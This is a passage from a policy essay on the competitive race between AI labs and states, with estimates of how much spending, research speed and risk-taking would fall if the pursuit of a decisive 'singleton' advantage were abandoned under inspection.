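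These positions may be compatible, since an agreement on how to test models is probably easier to defend in court than an agreement on how fast to improve them. A law that bound every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement. An exemption could even worsen the fear of a singleton, because outsiders might reasonably worry that leading labs allowed to coordinate their research would end up ruling together.

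Agreements between states address the security motive, and Amodei ranks them by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have rival countries test models before release, and an even harder one would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each country's deterrent.

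The comparison can be taken further than he takes it. A treaty that deliberately leaves each side able to retaliate commits both sides not to seek a decisive advantage. Under a speed limit on those terms, both states would renounce that aim and accept inspection, which would do more to end the fear of a singleton than any statement by a chief executive. Washington would also have to accept that China could still defend itself against American AI, which is hard to reconcile with "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance.

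### An estimate for each part of the race

Suppose every leading lab and both governments gave up any singleton ambition, and inspection convinced each of them that the others had done the same. Commercial competition and ordinary security rivalry would continue. The table gives estimates of how much each part of the race would decline over the next two years. The ranges are based on rough assumptions, not measurements.

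| Part of the race | Estimated fall | An observation that would raise the estimate | An observation that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry (number of serious competitors) | 0 to 10% | Investors stop funding labs that have no product once inspection begins | Such labs raise as much money as before |
| Spending | 2 to 9% | Labs keep signing computing contracts while their sales stay flat | Labs cut contracts as soon as sales disappoint |
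| Speed of research | 5 to 22% | Evaluators find labs holding back strong models to speed up their own research | Labs sell their best models as soon as they are ready |
| Risk accepted | 20 to 45% | Labs test for longer once they trust their rivals | Testing stays as short as before |

If AI labs gave up singleton aims, those with customers would carry on, but a lab like Safe Superintelligence, which has none, might not. If there are about ten serious competitors and one exists mainly because of concern about who might control superintelligence, its departure would shrink the field by a tenth. Giving up these aims could also attract new competitors, since a market is safer to enter when nobody can win it permanently. The share of labs that would leave would have been much higher in 2015, but giving up these aims now can't undo OpenAI's founding.

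**Spending.** The estimate assumes that singleton motives make winning worth 20 per cent more than ordinary incentives alone do, so removing them would cut the spending they affect by a sixth. In the low case, they affect only the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic currently buy, which is about a tenth of the four big companies' capital spending, and the total falls by about 2 per cent. In the high case, they affect the third that depends on the two labs' contracts, plus all of Meta's spending, which is included because Zuckerberg has said he fears being late. Together these make up 53 per cent of the total, which falls by about 9 per cent. The 20 per cent is a guess, and at 50 per cent both reductions would double. While chips are scarce, computing power would fall by less than spending.

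Giving up singleton aims would barely change the pace of public releases, because customers and rival products drive it. Internal research might slow down. If singleton motives account for between a tenth and a quarter of the computing that labs devote to research, and the pace of research grows with the square root of computing, removing those motives would slow research by 5 to 13 per cent. Greater trust would also make an agreement on a speed limit more likely. If the chance of an agreement rose from 10 to 30 per cent, and an agreement would halve the pace, the expected pace would fall by a further 10 per cent. Together with the 13 per cent slowdown, that would make research about 22 per cent slower (0.87 × 0.90 ≈ 0.78).

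**Risk.** The enmity model gives the largest effect. For the earlier follower who cares about profit and survival in a market where the loser gets nothing, enmity is 0.73 with both singleton ambition and fear of a rival's singleton, and 0.1 with neither. Removing both motives lowers the chance of disaster from 97 to 80 per cent (a little under a fifth) when the lead is 0.02, and from 93 to 50 per cent (nearly half) when the lead is 0.05. The model exaggerates the danger itself, so only these proportional reductions are useful. They also depend on the people in charge caring about survival as well as profit, so that ordinary competition hasn't already pushed precautions close to the minimum. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that competition hasn't pushed them that low.

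Most of the fall in risk depends on inspection. If every leader made a sincere promise that nobody could check, the fear would remain even though the ambition was gone. Enmity would fall only from 0.73 to 0.6, and with a lead of 0.05 the chance of disaster would fall from 93 to 92 per cent.
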